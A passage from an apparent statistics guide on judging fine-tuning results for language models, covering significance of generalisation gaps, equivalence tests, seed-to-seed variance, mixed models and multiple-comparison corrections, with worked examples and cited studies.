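| Discordance rate | 36% | 30% |
| Delta (points) | +20 | +10 |
| Exact McNemar p-value | below 0.00001 | 0.69 |

A test on 20 held-out prompts would usually miss a true gain of 20 points. The lack of a significant gain on those prompts is therefore no evidence that the gain there differs from the significant gain on the training prompts, and it doesn't show that the training failed to generalise.

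Gelman and Stern put this objection in the title of their paper, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). Gelman's blog post *the difference* (2005) gives an example. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first result is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is not. The difference between the two estimates is 15, with a standard error of 14.1, so it could easily be chance. Much larger differences in p-values can also mislead. In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman points out that two identical experiments can easily give p = 0.005 and p = 0.2.

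### Testing the gap itself

The two deltas come from different prompts, so their variances add up:

$$\text{Var}(\text{gap}) = \frac{q_1-d_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{q_2-d_2^2}{n_2}$$

Here $q$ is the discordance rate, $d$ the delta and $n$ the number of prompts, with subscript 1 for training prompts and 2 for held-out prompts. The team gets a variance of $0.32/200 + 0.29/20 = 0.0016 + 0.0145 = 0.0161$, which gives a standard error of 12.7 points. The measured gap is 10 points, with an interval from about −15 to +35 and a p-value of 0.43. The true gap could be zero, or it could be 20 points, in which case tuning might have done nothing for new prompts.

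The normal approximation is unreliable with 20 prompts on one side. A permutation test doesn't need it. The test repeatedly labels a random 20 of the 220 per-prompt differences "held-out" and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the observed gap.

The held-out prompts contribute 90% of the variance, so that is the set to enlarge:

| Training prompts | Held-out prompts | Margin of error for the gap (points) |
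|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | ±25 |
| 2,000 | 20 | ±24 |
| 110 | 110 | ±15 |
| 200 | 200 | ±11 |
| 200 | 2,000 | ±8 |

Ten times as many training prompts would barely help measure the generalisation gap. Splitting a fixed total evenly between training and held-out prompts is close to ideal when the variances are similar, as they are here. Detecting a true gap of 10 points with 80% power takes about 480 prompts of each kind, which is twice as many held-out prompts as detecting a 10-point gain takes. With only 200 training prompts, the minimum detectable gap is about 11 points, even with unlimited held-out prompts.

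A generalisation gap is evidence about learning only if the training and held-out prompts are similar. If the held-out prompts are harder, or the untuned model already passes most of them, tuning may improve the held-out score less for that reason alone. Choosing both sets at random from one pool prevents this.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey questions, mixing the majority answers of two demographic groups in different proportions. They used supervised fine-tuning alone or followed by DPO, reinforcement learning or both. They scored the models separately on questions that the training data had covered in different wording and on questions it had not covered. On both sets, the models moved towards the group with more answers in the training data, but they moved less on the uncovered questions, so the preference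 generalised only partly. The pattern appeared across three models and several training methods, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run. But all of those models answered the same few hundred questions, so the repetition is weak evidence about how other questions would have turned out.

### Supporting a claim of no gain or no gap

If the team wants to claim that nothing changed, for example that tuning did not reduce accuracy on other tasks, an equivalence test can support the claim. The team first chooses a margin, the largest change that would make no practical difference. It then tests two hypotheses at the 5% level, that the true delta is at or below the negative margin and that it is at or above the positive one. If it rejects both, it can claim that the delta lies within the margin. A quick way to run the test is to check whether the delta's 90% confidence interval lies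 entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each side has its own 5% test.

With 3 prompts gained and 3 lost on a set of 20, the delta is zero, but the 90% interval is ±20 points, which rules out only changes larger than that. The propaganda detector from Kmainasi and colleagues also had a delta of zero, but its 90% interval on 1,326 items is ±0.4 points, so it would pass an equivalence test with a margin of half a point.

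If the true delta is zero, reaching 80% power takes about $8.6\,v/M^2$ prompts, where $v$ is the variance of the per-prompt differences and $M$ is the margin. For a gap between two kinds of prompt, $v$ is the sum of the two kinds' variances, and the formula gives the number of prompts needed of each kind.

| Claim | Margin (points) | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| No change, discordance rate 10% | 5 | 343 |
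| No change, discordance rate 30% | 5 | 1,028 |
| No change, discordance rate 30% | 10 | 257 |
| No gap, variances as in the example | 10 | 523 of each kind |
| No gap, variances as in the example | 5 | 2,090 of each kind |

The numbers in the table are usually too low, because they assume a true change of exactly zero, which is rare. If tuning really adds 2 points and the discordance rate is 30%, showing that the change is within 5 points takes about 2,060 prompts, twice the number in the table.

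To claim that the training generalised, the team needs only a one-sided test, since a larger improvement on new prompts than on training prompts wouldn't count against the claim. Showing that the gap is below 10 points then takes about 380 prompts of each kind if the true gap is zero. A 10-point margin would make sense if the team expects a 20-point gain on the training prompts and would release the model for a 10-point gain on new ones. The team has to choose the margin before seeing the scores, because almost any result passes with a wide enough margin.

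In the example, the 90% interval for the gap runs from −11 to +31 points, so the team can't claim either that there is a gap or that there isn't one.

### How much training runs differ

The tests so far apply to one tuned checkpoint. A claim about the method, such as "DPO on this data teaches a model to ask for missing details", must also hold for other training runs. Runs differ because of the seed, a number that sets the order of the training data and any random starting values.

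Training runs with different seeds sometimes agree closely. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activations, then used DPO to make the reconstructions more informative. A judge scored reconstructions of 1,560 test texts from 0 to 1 on how well they supported answers about each text's gist. Across five seeds, the DPO models scored an average of 0.089 higher than the supervised models from the same seeds, with a paired standard deviation of 0.010. A t-interval for the mean gain runs from 0.077 to 0.101, and a sixth run should gain between 0.06 and 0.12.

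This is strong evidence that the gain doesn't depend on a lucky seed. It is weaker evidence that the reconstructions are better, because the model that judged the answers also supplied the rewards used to choose the DPO training pairs, and any resulting bias would affect all five runs.

Two other studies found small differences between runs. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds, with gains of 3.9 to 5.7 points. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a new preference-tuning method beat an existing one, SimPO, by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points on three fresh seeds. The paper reports the seed used during development separately, which is good practice because developers may have adjusted their settings until that seed did well. Although the gains on the three fresh seeds are similar, their t-interval is still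 wide, from 1.4 to 4.7 points.

Seeds mattered more in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026). Li trained a model with 1.5 billion weights five times with plain DPO and tested it on 1,319 school maths problems. The scores averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, more than the standard error of 1.4 points from the choice of problems. Three other runs of plain DPO in the same paper had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Both estimates are rough. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.5 points given the five runs, and from 0.3 to 3.8 given the three.

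Training runs with similar average scores can differ more on some types of question. *CaveBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, includes two models trained with KTO, a relative of DPO, that differ only in their seed. They scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, but 35.0% and 41.5% on the 200 questions involving four events, a difference of 13 answers. This is one of the largest differences among the six question lengths, and some of it is probably noise in the answers.

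The worst case of seed variation recorded here comes from supervised fine-tuning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent several weeks comparing training recipes for Greek reasoning models before they reran one recipe with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a wider range than any difference between recipes they had been trying to explain. They calculate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. At 80% power, the same formula gives 8 and 30. These figures are rough because the formula assumes normally distributed scores, and one collapse in three runs does not fit that assumption well. All three models still reasoned in Greek, so the recipe was reliable for its main purpose.

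Training runs can vary even when they share a seed. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the overall score had a standard deviation of about 0.004 across five DPO runs with the same seed, and about 0.003 across five runs with different seeds. Li, by contrast, found that supposedly independent runs were copies of each other because the software had ignored the seed when shuffling the data. A team whose runs all give exactly the same answers should check for this before concluding that its method is stable.

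### Analysing prompts and runs together

With $R$ training runs, $n$ prompts and $K$ answers per prompt, the variance of the average delta is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}\times\text{prompt}}}{Rn} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{RnK}$$

The first term covers differences in overall performance between runs, and the second covers prompts on which tuning helps more or less in every run. The third covers prompts that only some runs learn to handle, and the fourth covers randomness in the answers. Only the first term does not depend on $n$, so adding prompts does not reduce it.

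The formula follows the one that *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) uses for small game-playing agents tested on a set of maps. The prompt term drops out if the claim is only about the prompts in the test, just as the map term drops out in that paper when the claim is only about a fixed set of maps.

For an illustration, suppose runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.10, and the last two variances add up to 0.19 with one answer per prompt. The standard error of the average delta, in points, is then:

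| Held-out prompts | 1 run | 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| 234 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 3.0 | 1.3 |

A team with 20 prompts and one run should write more prompts before it trains again. Once it has a few hundred prompts, adding runs helps more than adding prompts. Five runs on 234 prompts give a smaller error than one run on 2,000 prompts and require scoring fewer answers. The table assumes that the team draws new answers from the untuned model for each run. If it reuses one set, any chance error in those answers affects all five deltas and doesn't average out.

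The team can estimate the error without special software. It calculates the delta for each run, takes the variance of those deltas and divides it by the number of runs. It then averages each prompt's differences across runs, takes the variance of those averages and divides it by the number of prompts. The sum of the two results is a slightly cautious estimate of the total variance. For example, five runs on 234 prompts might give deltas of 5, 8, 9, 14 and 14 points, and the prompt averages might have a variance of 0.138, or 1,380 squared points. The sum is $3.1 + 5.9 = 9.0$ squared points, so the average delta of 10 points has a standard error of 3 points. Treating all 1,170 differences as independent would give a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is far too small.

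A mixed model serves the same purpose and handles missing data better. In R's lme4 package, the formula is `difference ~ 1 + (1 | run) + (1 | prompt)`. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives a similar formula for raw scores, with random effects for sessions and items. Applied to tuning, that formula would assume that tuning has the same effect on every prompt and in every run, which usually makes the standard error too small. The paper notes that random slopes, which let the effect vary, may be needed. Modelling the differences directly also lets the effect vary, but with a simpler formula.

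Another option is to resample both runs and prompts at random and see how much the average changes. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) did this and got wider intervals than from resampling prompts alone. However, it had only three runs, which is too few for either resampling or a mixed model to reliably estimate the variation between runs.

A simple test of the method treats each run's delta as one observation. The sign-flip test needs at least six runs to reach significance. A t-test can reach it with fewer, but relies on the deltas being roughly normal. Both tests cover only new runs on the same prompts, so the claim about new prompts still needs the combined standard error.

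Reducing each run to a verdict, as in "three of our five runs showed a significant gain", is a mistake. Reveron-Fonseca found that about ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point difference in success rate between two types of agent. Detecting the same difference from a yes-or-no verdict on whether each agent had learned the task would have taken about a hundred, because 76% of the variance in the verdict was evaluation noise.

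Repeating an experiment with several seeds still tests only one model and one dataset. In Li's experiments, SimPO was the worst of five training methods on the 1.5-billion-weight model, at 38.7%, and the best on a 7-billion-weight model, at 85.8%. More seeds on the small model would have increased confidence in SimPO's low ranking without showing that it didn't hold for the large model.

### Several methods or prompt categories

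Ten independent tests at the 5% level have up to a $1 - 0.95^{10} = 40\%$ chance of at least one false positive. The exact McNemar test is conservative, so with 20 prompts and a discordance rate of 25%, the chance is about 9%. Under Holm's correction, the smallest of the ten p-values must be below 0.005, which requires nine discordant pairs, all in the same direction, or a gain of 45 points on 20 prompts.

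Tests that share prompts or models are usually correlated, which makes false positives somewhat less likely. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six pairwise tests was significant in 19% of the simulations, compared with 26% for independent tests. With the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, the rate was 4%.

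Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. Only two of those three remained significant in a mixed model. The third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. It would probably have been significant under Holm's correction, since the third-smallest of 15 p-values only has to be below 0.0038. The mixed model needed a random effect for each question. With random effects only for subjects, the standard error of a difference between models was 1.57 points instead of 1.30, because the analysis lost most of the benefit of giving every model the same questions.

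The paper recommends starting with one overall test of whether the models differ, and comparing pairs of models only if that test is significant. The Friedman test is suitable for pass/fail scores, and with two models it reduces to the chi-square version of McNemar's test.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false claims of a difference, but it makes a failure to find one even less informative. Li compared 19 variants of DPO with the plain version, using five runs each. No variant was significantly better after a Bonferroni correction, so Li concluded that changing the loss function brings negligible gains. But the best variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher than plain DPO (p = 0.013), with an uncorrected interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. That estimate is probably too high, because ORPO was the best of 19. Still, showing that the gain is negligible would require an equivalence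 test, and this result would fail one with any margin below about 6 points.

The same errors can arise when comparing prompt categories. If a team splits 234 prompts into ten categories, each has about 23, and its delta has a standard error of about 11 points. Even if tuning adds exactly 10 points in every category, the highest measured delta will be about +27 on average and the lowest about −7. A report that tuning "helps with travel requests but harms cooking requests" could easily be describing this noise. To claim that categories differ, the team should test the difference between their deltas, just as it would for training and held-out prompts.

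The simplest protection is to name a single main comparison in advance, so that it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Reveron-Fonseca planned three main comparisons and corrected for all three, although one was never run, and reported later ideas as exploratory, without a verdict. A team could likewise make the overall delta on held-out prompts its main result and use the categories to decide what to test on the next set of prompts.
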